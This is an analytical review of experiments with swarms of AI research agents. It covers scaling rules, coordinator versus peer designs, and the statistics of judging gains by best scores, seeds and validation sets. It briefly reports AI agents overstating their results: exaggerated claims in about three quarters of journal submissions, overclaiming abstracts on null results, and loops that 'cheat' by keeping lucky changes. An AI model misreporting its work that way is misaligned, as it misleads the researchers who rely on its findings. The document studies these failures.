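Suppose a new training method raises accuracy by 2 points, with a standard error of 2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +6. The gain isn't statistically significant, but the true effect could be as large as 6 points, so the experiment hasn't shown that the method is useless. If agents in a swarm treat the result as proof that the method doesn't work, they can put a promising method on the dead-end register.

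Agents also mistook equipment faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions. Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Maier gives no comparable count for their papers, so it's unclear whether the agents made them more often.

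### Comparisons with human papers

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar preprints by human researchers from the same months. Two Gemini models rated each text on 10-point scales without seeing the authors' names. The agents' papers scored about 2 points higher both for experimental rigor and for how well their claims matched their evidence, and 1.3 points higher for reproducibility. The human papers scored 0.4 points higher for novelty and 0.3 higher for significance.

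News reports turned this into a general finding. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) opens by saying that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans'. But Maier reports that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which followed a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones, so the procedure apparently mattered more than membership in the society.

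The ratings are doubtful. In the same study, all 21 setups in which a model judged papers from their text failed a basic check that used papers with scrambled words. The Gemini judges in the main comparison also read only the text. They rated the agents' claims as much better matched to the evidence, although most of the agents' abstracts on null results claimed more than the evidence supported. Agents' papers tend to include many caveats and traceable numbers, and a judge that can't run the code may rate papers higher for that style.

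Other evidence suggests that models are poor judges of research. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. The study covered ideas rather than finished papers, but the small novelty gap in the Gemini ratings depends on the same kind of automated judgment.

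A second comparison, on continual learning, found a much larger gap in novelty. Continual learning means training a model on new material without making it forget the old, and it was the agents' largest line of research. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences.

| | Agents' studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
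| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test setup the agents had built themselves. When agents and humans studied the same question, only the humans turned their answer into something others in the field could use.

These figures exaggerate the difference in ability. Conferences select papers for novelty and tend to reject methods that don't beat existing ones, but nobody filtered the agents' studies this way. The human papers may have come from many more attempts. The human operators' choice of topics could also have steered the agents toward diagnosis. A fairer comparison would count new concepts in all human preprints on the subject, or have the same conferences review the agents' work. Still, selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap between 20% and 90%. The agents' habit of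 stopping at a diagnosis also resembles what Station's agents did on the harder parts of each paper.

### Crowding around an early leader

A society should have an advantage over isolated laboratories if later agents build on earlier work. Long citation chains, in which one study cites a second that cites a third, can mean that knowledge is accumulating. The chains in the society were no longer than random citation would have produced. Some agents clearly used each other's warnings and corrections, but there was no sign of long lines of research in which each study built on the last.

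The study also included controlled trials of what happens when agents can see each other's scores. According to Maier, the agents crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. These trials are better evidence of cause than the rest of the society's records, although Maier doesn't give the size of the effect or the number of trials.

This fits the loss of variety in Anthropic's teams and suggests a likely reason for it. An early leader may be ahead by luck, or because its approach gives quick gains and then stalls. Once every agent can see the ranking, copying the leader looks safest to each of them, even though the group would learn more if some tried something else. A swarm could share methods, code and failures from the start but hide the scores until each agent has worked on its own idea for a while. This would slow the swarm somewhat whenever the early leader really was the best.

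Station had no scores to show its agents, which may have protected it from this kind of crowding. Its agents could still follow each other's interests, and one of the Meta Reflection prompts has agents consider whether they are just copying the prevailing direction.

*A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes spreading the work out earlier, when a swarm allocates its computing budget. Agents would submit competing proposals, independent reviewers would choose which to fund, and a human would control only the total budget. The reviewers could deliberately fund different directions before any agent had taken the lead. But a proposal has no results or code to check, so the reviewers would have to judge it from its text alone, which the journal's referees did badly even with finished papers.

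## Whether more agents help, and whether a coordinator does better

A laboratory with extra tokens can run more agents or let one agent work longer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, compared the two options in a 2026 post, *Swarm Scaling*. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found that giving a swarm ten times as many agents helps about as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens.

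### The price of speed

Under Ord's rule, *N* agents using *t* tokens each perform about as well as one agent using *N*^λ × *t* tokens, where λ is the rule's only parameter. This parameter would be 1 if splitting the tokens among many agents lost nothing, and 0 if extra agents added nothing. Ten agents perform about as well as one agent using three to five times as many tokens as each of them, so λ is about 0.5 to 0.7 (log₁₀ 3 to log₁₀ 5).

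To match a single agent that uses *T* tokens, each of *N* agents needs *T*/*N*^λ tokens, for a total of *N*^(1−λ) × *T*. In Ord's example, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5, four agents each need half as many tokens as a single agent, or twice as many in total. Because they run in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time.

| Agents | Time compared with one agent | Total tokens compared with one agent |
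|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38–50% | 1.5–2 times |
| 10 | 20–32% | 2–3 times |
| 100 | 4–10% | 4–10 times |
| 1,000 | 0.8–3% | 8–32 times |

Economists use a similar parameter for human researchers and call the loss "stepping on toes". Duplicated work could explain much of this loss. In the earlier example, ten agents chose among twenty ideas, favored a few, and covered only about 5.5 different ideas. One agent running ten experiments in sequence could cover ten. This duplication alone would lower λ from 1 to 0.74.

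A swarm that divides its work better might therefore have a higher λ. But Clark doesn't say what tasks Ord's swarms worked on or whether they had a coordinator, so the figure is only a rough guide for research swarms. Ord had hoped for a lower figure, because an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, is more likely if extra copies of an AI researcher contribute a lot.

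Ord's rule can't hold for arbitrarily many agents, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates research as a network of steps, where an agent can start a step only after the steps it builds on are finished. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step is a variant of one in the layer above, and some also merge other earlier steps, much as a training script combines several changes.

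Each step's value is its best parent's value plus a random change. About five in six changes are improvements near the top, but only about one in three in the deepest layer. Deeper steps also take longer, from 1 unit of time at the top to 10 at the bottom. Chai fitted the pattern of branching and merging to two real automated searches, one for a better way to train language models and one for a better image generator. In both, the best result came more than 90% of the way down.

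With these settings, a chain through all 17 layers takes about 94 units of time, at an average of 5.5 per step. All the steps together take roughly 3,000 units, because most are in the upper layers, where steps are quick. So a swarm could finish the task at most about 30 times as fast as one agent. By Ord's rule, it would need between 130 and 900 agents to reach that speed, and adding more would not make it faster.

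The simulation also favors swarms in other ways. In Chai's standard swarm, a coordinator starts new agents on steps that are ready. All the steps are defined in advance, so agents don't have to think of them, and no two agents propose the same experiment in different words. A swarm that had to invent its own experiments without a coordinator would probably do worse.

### Speed and harder problems

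Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents helps a lot with finishing work sooner but much less with solving harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop altogether. These gains are far smaller than those researchers assume in models that predict an intelligence explosion.

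Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew by 60%. This is weak evidence about swarms, since experiments also need GPUs, which tokens can't replace. Naam says that he has less data than he would like and that the returns may change. The economist Noah Smith, who republished the essay, doubts that the limits of swarms matter much while the underlying models keep improving so quickly.

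The best reply to Naam is that a large gain in speed can decide whether anyone solves a problem at all. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a $1 million prize. *The Dot and the Swarm* (ClawBeat, 2026) reports that thousands of agents (10,000, according to VentureBeat) worked on it for 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages. People set the goals and changed the direction once, and the agents organized the rest themselves. By Ord's rule, a single agent would have needed one to six years.

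A lone agent may not keep making progress if it runs for longer. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes gains that stop once a model uses as much computing per task as it ever did in training from gains that continue past that point. Tillman expects multi-agent methods, among other advances, to raise the limit on the second kind. If so, a swarm could solve problems that a single agent would never solve, however long it ran.

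Still, nobody gave the Navier–Stokes problem to a smaller swarm for comparison, so we can't tell from the result how many of the agents were needed. VentureBeat also reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the swarm had benefited from a researcher's private data.

The value of extra agents may also depend on their task. Pal, Wang and Buehler compared connected and isolated agents in a simulated world. Downes (2026) reports in *SwarmWorld* that contact between agents was most valuable when they had to build and maintain a whole set of technologies, not when they only had to find a single record-breaking object. Karpathy's loop searches for a single record, so this finding suggests it is a poor test of the benefits of contact between agents.

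### A coordinator and peers on the same tasks

Whatever the number of agents, a laboratory has to decide whether to put one of them in charge. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **No communication:** agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together.
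- **Coordinator:** one agent hands out the work and checks it.
- **Peers:** every agent discusses the task with every other agent, in rounds.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the work, but agents can also talk to each other.

The first version of the study covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate for each kind of team.

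| Task | Single agent | No communication | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Every kind of team did much worse than one agent on crafting, where even the hybrid scored 39% lower. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A coordinator split this among three agents: one looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory, which everyone could already see, and only the third did any necessary work. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total number of reasoning rounds, so each agent in a team had fewer, and messages used up some of them. In financial analysis, by contrast, agents could search news, company filings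 and other sources at the same time.

Peers did better than a coordinator on three of the four tasks, but never by more than about five percentage points. Each average comes from 450 to 900 attempts, so chance could easily produce a difference of two or three points. The results don't support a general preference for either arrangement. Peers also didn't save much communication, since their overhead was 263% of the single agent's use, compared with 285% for a coordinator.

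A later revision added two programming benchmarks, with only 20 tasks each. All the teams did slightly worse than a single agent at fixing software bugs. On command-line tasks, the team with a coordinator did 19% worse than a single agent, while the team whose agents didn't communicate did 2% better. Based on all six benchmarks, Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents lowers performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time.

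Kim and colleagues' poor results for agents that don't communicate probably don't carry over to Karpathy's loop. In their study, the program joined the agents' answers together, good and bad. When agents improve a training script, each version gets a score, so a program can keep only the best one. This makes several independent attempts much more competitive in this kind of research than in Kim and colleagues' tests.

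Research also falls somewhere between crafting and financial analysis in how much of the work can be done in parallel. Agents can test a new learning rate and a new attention window at the same time, but they can't improve on a new best configuration until one of them has found it.

### Choosing roles in turn

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) reports an experiment with about 25,000 task runs and up to 256 agents. Teams whose members chose their own roles beat teams with a coordinator by 14%, but the winning protocol, called Sequential, has a fixed order imposed from outside. Each agent reads all the finished work of those before it, chooses a role, and either contributes or sits out. Dochkina compares this to a sports draft, in which each team picks a player knowing all the earlier picks.

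A pilot test with eight agents compared four protocols. A language model graded the answers on accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness, and Dochkina converted the grades to a scale from 0.25 to 1.

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each chooses in turn, after reading the finished work so far | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 |
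| Broadcast | All announce a role, then all choose again | 0.510 |
| Shared | All choose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

The two protocols that gave agents the most freedom did worst. Under the Shared protocol, agents couldn't see what the others were doing on the current task, so they duplicated roles. The coordinator beat these agents by 27%.

The 14% figure comes from a later test with 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where Sequential scored 0.875 and the coordinator 0.767. That difference is a little under two points on the grader's 16-point total. With two open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, Sequential's lead over the coordinator was about 12%.

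This comparison changes two things. Under Sequential, agents choose their own roles and build on finished work. The coordinator's agents are assigned roles and all work at the same time, so they do neither. Dochkina could have separated the two by having a coordinator assign the roles and then letting the agents work in order. If that team had also scored 0.875, the benefit would have come from reading finished work rather than from choosing roles.

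For research swarms, the more useful lesson may well be the value of reading what other agents have done. A board that agents check before every experiment gives them much the same information as Sequential does, and it doesn't need a fixed order. Agents still can't see the results of experiments that are running. Sequential would be very slow for research. If 16 agents took turns running five-minute experiments, one round would take 80 minutes.

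The tasks also differ from research. The agents wrote answers to invented business problems, such as planning a change to a company's security system. The grader had no evidence of how the plans would work in practice, and Dochkina acknowledges that such graders may give longer answers higher scores.

The study's finding on team size is even harder to apply. Quality stayed at about 0.96 as teams grew from 64 to 256 agents, while the cost rose to 4.6 times as much. But these were the easiest tasks, and scores were already so high that there was almost no room for improvement. In the largest teams, about 45% of the agents chose to do nothing.

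### CORAL

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that repeatedly improve a program, which neither of the previous two studies did. The agents share a file system that holds every attempt and its score, notes on what they have learned, and reusable tools. Each agent decides what to read, which program to start from and what to try next.

CORAL has no planner, but a central program interrupts the agents with reminders, which Qu and colleagues call heartbeats. The first kind reminds an agent to take notes. The second, sent after a set number of attempts, reminds it to organize the notes and turn useful procedures into tools. The third, sent after several attempts without improvement, prompts it to consider a different approach. The program therefore controls when agents are prompted to change direction, but it doesn't choose the new direction for them.

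Qu and colleagues compared teams of four agents with single agents. When the task was to speed up code for a simulated processor, one agent cut it to 1,350 cycles and four agents cut it to 1,103. On 11 other tasks in mathematics and computer systems, four agents running on a weaker model did better than one every time, by 0.2% to 21%. But the team and the single agent had the same amount of time, so the four agents had roughly four times as much computing.

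Four connected agents beat the best of four independent ones on all three tasks tried. This comparison was meant to check that extra computing didn't explain the gains, and most of the public runs lacked such a control. But the two groups may not have made equal numbers of attempts. On the processor task, the single agent made 56 attempts before it stopped improving, and the connected team made 596. Four independent agents would have made only about 224, unless they kept going longer than the single agent did.

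This could be a real advantage of sharing, since another agent's result can give an agent something new to try after its own ideas run out. The independent agents may also have stopped too soon. Restarting them with an empty chat history, as Cai and colleagues did, might have kept them going.

Qu and colleagues also traced which agents built on each other's programs. On the processor task, 36% of attempts started from another agent's program, and these produced 66% of the new records. This is weaker evidence for collaboration than it may seem, because agents are most likely to borrow the current best program, which is also the easiest one to turn into a new record. If four equally good agents always started from the best program, about 75% of records would build on another agent's program by chance alone.

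The notes may help for reasons mostly unrelated to teamwork. When Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing notes and tools, its result on the processor task worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601.

### A shepherd for research agents

*SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) argues for a coordinator. It claims that agents with a shared memory give up their own directions as soon as one of them takes the lead, as Maier also reported. In its system, a Shepherd agent reads summaries of all the work and starts other agents, called searchers, which see only the work that led to their own starting point.

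The Shepherd controls the search in three ways. It chooses which earlier program, possibly the original, a searcher starts from. It decides whether the searcher gets a clean chat history, to encourage new ideas, or its predecessor's history, to continue refining an old one. And it can add a short message, such as a list of ideas other searchers have already explored. It isn't allowed to tell a searcher what to try. When it could, it tended to get stuck on a few ideas itself.

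Virk and colleagues compared the Shepherd's team with CORAL on 15 tasks. Both used Claude Opus 4.6 and had $50 per task. The Shepherd's team did better on ten, equally well on two and worse on three, though some of the differences were tiny. Its searchers also rewrote about 3.2 times as many lines per attempt as CORAL's agents.

The advantage looks less certain when compared with CORAL's own published results. Ten of the tasks also appear in Qu and colleagues' study, where a single agent used the same language model. The following six tasks best show the difference.

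| Task | Shepherd's team | CORAL, four agents, run by Virk and colleagues | CORAL, one agent, reported by Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing (higher is better) | 0.797 | 0.740 | 0.823 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.4565 | 1.4623 | 1.4557 |
| Balancing load between GPUs (higher is better) | 0.1436 | 0.1467 | 0.149 |
| Ordering database queries (higher is better) | 0.733 | 0.720 | 0.731 |
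| Scheduling transactions (higher is better) | 4,367 | 4,202 | 4,566 |
| Moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 618.0 | 618.0 | 618.4 |

CORAL's single agent beat the Shepherd's team on four of these tasks and nearly matched it on the other two. On the remaining four shared tasks, the differences were negligible. Virk and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce CORAL's reported results. They ran each system once per task because the full set cost about $1,700, while Qu and colleagues averaged four runs. The budgets may also have differed. But if one agent can match the Shepherd's team under some conditions, the ten wins are weak evidence that research needs a coordinator.

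A smaller test by Virk and colleagues better isolates the coordinator's effect. They compared a reduced Shepherd, which could only choose starting points, with agents that had no coordinator and read one another's attempts in a shared history. Both setups had 60 attempts per task and used the same model for the searchers. The agents without a coordinator worked in synchronized rounds, in five arrangements ranging from five agents for 12 rounds to 30 agents for two. On four of the five tasks, the reduced Shepherd beat the best of these arrangements by 2% to 7%, averaged over three runs. On the fifth, the two were almost equal.

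This is close to a direct comparison between an orchestrator and a shared board, but the orchestrator had a better model. The searchers ran on MiniMax M2.5, and the Shepherd ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because MiniMax couldn't handle the job. Virk and colleagues consider this fair because the Shepherd contributed no ideas. But the test was about choosing where to start, and the stronger model made that choice only in the Shepherd's group. The result may show only that it helps to have a better model choose.

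The test also gives a reason to doubt that running experiments in sequence is always at least as good as running them in parallel. Without a coordinator, 10 to 20 agents running three to six rounds each usually did best, and fewer agents with longer runs did worse. An agent can learn from earlier results only if it will change its approach, and in the longer runs the agents mostly kept refining the same one. But Virk and colleagues didn't try a single agent with all 60 attempts.

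Their longest example shows how a coordinator can help. The task was to speed up a language model's text generation using a smaller model that predicts the next words. The Shepherd's team made it 4.58 times as fast, compared with 2.26 times for CORAL and 1.80 for Karpathy's loop. Most of the gain came from processing several questions together, a standard technique that the other two never tried. The 23rd searcher to finish found this technique after starting again from the original program, although others had already made progress in different directions.

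That result deserves somewhat less weight because the Shepherd's team had spent about 11 more hours analyzing the problem before it began. Its faster program also answered 60.6% of the test questions correctly, down from 65.8%, while Karpathy's loop lost no accuracy.

The Shepherd also needed a lot of guidance. With little guidance, it concentrated its searchers on the leading approach and told them what to try, so Virk and colleagues had to write instructions against both. An orchestrator can therefore cause the same crowding as a shared board.

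Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, offers another argument for a coordinator. Its swarms assign all planning to some agents and all coding to others, so neither group fills its memory with details that only the other needs. Cursor suspects that this separation matters more than working in parallel. But a swarm can separate the two jobs without giving any agent authority over the others, as AutoScientists does with analyst agents that only propose experiments.

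### Why the results conflict

These studies use the word "coordinator" for very different jobs. Dochkina's coordinator makes one plan before any work begins and can't change it, while the Shepherd reads every result before choosing the next starting points. This difference may explain why Dochkina's coordinator lost to agents who could read each other's finished work, while the Shepherd beat agents who could do the same. A coordinator seems to need up-to-date results at least as much as its agents do.

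The comparisons also control for different things. Kim and colleagues matched the number of reasoning rounds, while Virk and colleagues matched spending in one test and the number of attempts in another. Dochkina gave every team the same tasks but not the same working time. Without such controls, a team can win just by using more resources. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Research, which scored 90% higher than a single agent on the company's own test but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Station's large lead over two centrally controlled systems has a similar weakness, because Station also used a different mix of language models.

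Better models may need less direction. In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024), appointing a leader made teams of three agents up to 30% more efficient. *Tool-RoCo* (2025) reported that agents sharing a robot task readily called in others but failed to dismiss them at the right time. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he once expected people to organize agent teams much as they design companies, but now thinks agents can learn to organize themselves.

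Those three accounts concern different tasks, so they can't establish a trend. Dochkina compared models more directly, by testing teams of eight agents that either organized themselves freely or kept fixed roles. Organizing freely raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. But GLM-5 gained 12% from the Sequential setup, so a weaker model can still manage without a coordinator if it can see what the other agents have finished.

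None of these studies compares gossip, a shared board and an orchestrator on the same experiments. Virk and colleagues' small test compares a shared board with an orchestrator. The study of search-and-rescue drones comes closest to covering all three, although its peers didn't gossip at random. The effect of replacing a board with gossip in machine learning research is still unmeasured.

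## What a rising score can and cannot show

Most of the results so far are best scores, such as the lowest val_bpb that a group of agents reached. A best score can never get worse as experiments accumulate, so a chart of it will look like progress even if none of the agents' changes has any effect.

### The best of a hundred useless changes

Suppose a swarm tests 100 changes to a training script, and none of them has any real effect. The scores will still differ, because even a useless change can alter the randomness in training, as a new random seed would. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the best of the 100 will look about 2.5σ better than the original script. The best of 2,300, which is roughly how many experiments autoresearch@home ran in four days, will look about 3.5σ better.

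Published estimates of σ for Karpathy's task differ. *AutoScientists* gives 0.0007 from rerunning five programs with new seeds, and 0.0010 from seven pairs of runs. The statistician agent in autoresearch@home found a variation of about 0.002, which may not be a standard deviation.

| σ | Apparent gain, best of 100 | Apparent gain, best of 2,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0035 |
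| 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

The largest gain autoresearch@home reported was 0.007, from halving the batch size. With σ at 0.002, luck alone could produce a gain that large at least once in 2,300 useless changes. The gain is credible mainly because Karpathy's agent and the AutoScientists swarm also gained from halving the batch size in their own runs.

Many real changes make a model clearly worse, so fewer than 100 could plausibly get the best score. This makes little difference, because the best of 50 still looks 2.2σ better.

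The number of improvements is also misleading. If no change has any effect and scores differ only by chance, the first experiment has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original score, the next has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Adding these chances gives about four "improvements" in 100 experiments and seven in 2,300. Most of them come early, so the chart drops quickly and then flattens, as it would if the agents were running out of good ideas.

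Karpathy's chart has 15 kept improvements in 83 experiments, where luck alone would produce about four. So some of the 15 were very probably real, but the count can't show which ones. At least one was pure luck, because the last kept improvement was a change of the random seed from 42 to 137, as a commenter noticed in a Hacker News thread started by simonpure.

The same calculation helps with a test by the chipmaker Cerebras, described in *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026). Two OpenAI models each ran the loop for six hours on the same H100. GPT-5.4 kept 67% of its changes and Codex-Spark kept 17%. The GPU time spent on rejected changes implies roughly 12 and 29 proposals respectively, so they kept about eight and five. Luck would produce two and three, so only GPT-5.4's count is far above chance. Both models found that lowering the learning rate over more of the training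 run helped, which is better evidence than either count.

### What a second seed repairs

Agents can get an unbiased estimate of how good the winning program is by rerunning it with a new seed and reporting only the new score. Averaging the new score with the original, lucky one keeps half of the error. If they run all 100 useless changes twice and pick the one with the best average, it will still look about 1.8σ better, because they have again chosen the luckiest of 100.

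A champion's lucky score also makes real improvements look like failures. If the champion's recorded score is 2.5σ better than its true average, a change that improves the program by 1σ has about a 7% chance of beating that record in one run. The second-seed rule in AutoScientists reduces this problem but still accepts about a quarter of useless changes.

More seeds cost more time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each of the two programs needs about

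*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/Δ²

runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to a reinforcement learning task where σ is 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds for each program, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

On Karpathy's script, several of the swarm's accepted changes lowered val_bpb by about 0.0005. With σ at 0.0007, confirming one of these would take 31 runs each of the program with and without the change, or about five GPU-hours. One run of each is usually enough to confirm a change as large as the 0.0090 drop from halving the batch size. A swarm therefore has enough compute to confirm its large improvements but not every small one.

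There are ways to use fewer runs. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures the noise by running an unchanged baseline on several seeds before the search, then counts only gains that exceed the noise by a set margin. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents could run tests that needed little compute however they liked, but a record required eight runs on fixed seeds with an average loss below 3.27859, slightly under the target of 3.28. With this margin, the chance that a false record passes by luck is about one in a thousand, and the chance of at least one false record in 100 such claims is about 10%.

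Some of these agents also compared programs on the same seed, which let them detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute. This worked because most of the noise came from the choice of seed, and only a little from the GPUs, which don't give exactly the same result twice. After each new record, the best agents also removed earlier changes from their champion one at a time and dropped those that no longer helped. This can remove changes that were accepted by luck.

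Running a program with many seeds measures only that program, and an agent may have implemented a good idea badly or a poor one unusually well. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had agents write new programs for the same ideas across 31 classification tasks. The programs selected for their high scores were about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than fresh implementations of the same ideas. In one analysis, nearly all of the difference came from a single task, so the typical difference is uncertain. Still, several implementations test an idea better than one does. Given the resources required in that study, running each of several implementations with one seed was the most efficient choice.

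### Using up the validation set

Rerunning a program with a new seed doesn't help if the program only suits the validation text, because every rerun uses the same text.

Suppose each of 100 changes is useless in general but shifts the score on the validation text by a random amount, with a standard deviation of τ. Picking the best change would produce an apparent gain of 2.5τ. But Karpathy's loop keeps every change that improves the score and builds on it. If the effects add up and there is no other noise, the loop keeps about 50 changes worth 0.8τ each, for a total of 40τ. On new text, the entire gain would disappear. The loop used the validation text to choose which code to keep, so that text became part of the training signal even though the model never trained on it.

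A swarm that shares results can use up a validation set faster than separate agents can. If six agents each run 100 such experiments alone, the best of their champions will show a false gain of about 47τ. If they share every success, all 600 experiments contribute to one champion, and the false gain reaches 240τ. Real improvements accumulate in the same way, which is why agents share results.

For Karpathy's script, τ is probably tiny, because the validation text has about 21 million tokens. If the difference between two versions of the model varied by 0.3 bits from token to token, its average over the whole text would be off by only about 0.00002 bits per byte. The true figure is somewhat higher, since tokens in the same document are related. But seed noise is probably still many times larger, so the loop can hardly detect which changes suit the text, and lucky seeds are the bigger danger.

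Small benchmarks are much easier to overfit. On 500 questions, the size of the set the AgentRxiv laboratories used, the scores of two equally good systems that disagree on 10% of the answers will typically differ by about 1.4 points. An agent could mistake this difference for a discovery, and it would see the same difference every time it reran the same questions.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) measured how often this misleads agents that improve themselves using one benchmark. It compared eight rules for accepting changes and checked the accepted changes on separate data. In three example runs out of 30, simply taking the best candidate led to 35 accepted changes, six of which were false improvements. A strict rule, which requires more evidence as the number of tests grows, accepted only two changes in those runs, neither of which was a false improvement. Over all 30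 runs, the strict rule improved the system by 2.35 points on average, compared with 7.04 for taking the best candidate. Accepting a few false improvements may therefore do less harm than rejecting most of the real ones. The study's own rule improved the system by 7.02 points on average and accepted no false improvements in the three example runs.

The easiest way to check for overfitting is to use a fresh test set. The owner of a swarm can hold back some text from the same source and use it once, at the end, to score the original script and the final champion. If the gain is smaller than on the validation text, the difference is an estimate of how much the agents overfitted. If the agents see the result and keep experimenting, the test set starts to become another validation set. *AutoScientists* acknowledges that its agents consulted val_bpb throughout the search, and it doesn't report a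 final score on fresh text for the training script.

Testing a change on a new dataset shows more than testing it on a fresh sample from the old one, because a change can be a real improvement for one kind of data and useless for another. For instance, Anthropic's agents had methods that worked on chat data and carried over to mathematics but not always to code.

Testing on a larger model can show whether an improvement holds at a size that people care about. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* says Karpathy's loop was useful in practice because its improvements transferred from 12 layers to 24. This test is important when the loop uses five-minute training runs, because some changes help only by letting the model take more steps before time runs out. Those extra steps may help much less in a run that lasts weeks. But Karpathy tested the changes together, so some may have done nothing.

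### Five minutes on different machines

Karpathy acknowledged that scores from five-minute runs on different machines aren't comparable. The AutoScientists champion completes 1,293 training steps on an H100 but would complete about 129 on a machine a tenth as fast, so a leaderboard that mixes machines may reflect hardware speed instead of the quality of the ideas.

Comparing each machine only with itself doesn't fully solve this, because a change that helps on one machine can hurt on another. The last change in the AutoScientists log removed one of the model's eight layers. This made the model 8% smaller but allowed 14% more steps, and the score improved. On a much faster chip, the model would already get plenty of steps, so removing a layer might make it worse.

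Counting steps or tokens instead of minutes makes scores much easier to compare, but a machine a tenth as fast would then need 50 minutes for an experiment that takes the faster one 5. It also changes what agents look for. In the AutoScientists log, three of the seven improvements worked by making each step faster, which would no longer count as an improvement. Prime Intellect's speedrun counts steps, so making each step slower doesn't hurt an agent's score there.

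A volunteer swarm would do better to use the five-minute runs only for screening. Each owner would first run the unchanged script a few times to set a local baseline, and the agent would report its gain over that baseline. Before the swarm adopted a new champion, a reference machine would run the candidate on three seeds and compare its scores with the current champion's on the same seeds and machine.

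If one in 20 of autoresearch@home's 2,300 experiments had claimed a record, the reference machine would have had 115 candidates to check. At 15 minutes each, the checks would have taken about 29 GPU-hours, adding 15% to the 192 hours the experiments took. Checking would also delay each new champion by at least 15 minutes. Somebody would have to provide the reference machine, and the decentralized swarm would then rely on a central checker unless several owners of the same GPU model took turns. Ideas that help only on laptops would never pass the check.

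### Controls for communication

Even if a gain is real and the machines are identical, communication between the agents may not have caused it. To show that it did, a researcher needs to compare the swarm with three other groups.

| Control group | What it rules out if the swarm still does better |
|---|---|
| One agent with the same total tokens and GPU time | The swarm won only because it had more computing |
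| The same agents working independently, with the best result taken | The swarm won only because it made several separate attempts |
| The same agents and shared board, with an orchestrator assigning the work | The swarm won only because its agents shared results, whoever made the decisions |

The single agent should get the same instructions as the swarm and keep its own log of failures, or the test will partly compare prompts. The independent agents need the same total budget and mix of models as the swarm. Choosing the best of six final scores favors them slightly, by about 1.3σ if their programs are equally good, so the researcher should rerun each group's winner before comparing.

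None of the research experiments described so far included all three groups. Qu and colleagues came close to making the comparison with independent agents, and Virk and colleagues came close to making the one with an orchestrator.

These comparisons also have to be repeated over whole runs. A swarm that runs 500 experiments produces 500 scores, but they all depend on the same early discoveries, the same champion and the same notes. If an agent happens to find a good batch size in the first hour, every later experiment benefits. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a similar example from computer networks, where a million data packets from one simulation count as only one independent test. It recommends at least ten separate runs, and preferably 30.

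The final scores from three full runs of the AutoScientists swarm had a standard deviation of 0.0010. The swarm led the single agent by 0.0013 after 50 experiments. Gao, Fang and Zitnik would have needed about ten runs of each system to reliably detect a true difference of that size, assuming both vary equally. Together, these runs would take about 83 GPU-hours, or about $330 at $4 an hour, plus the cost of the language models.

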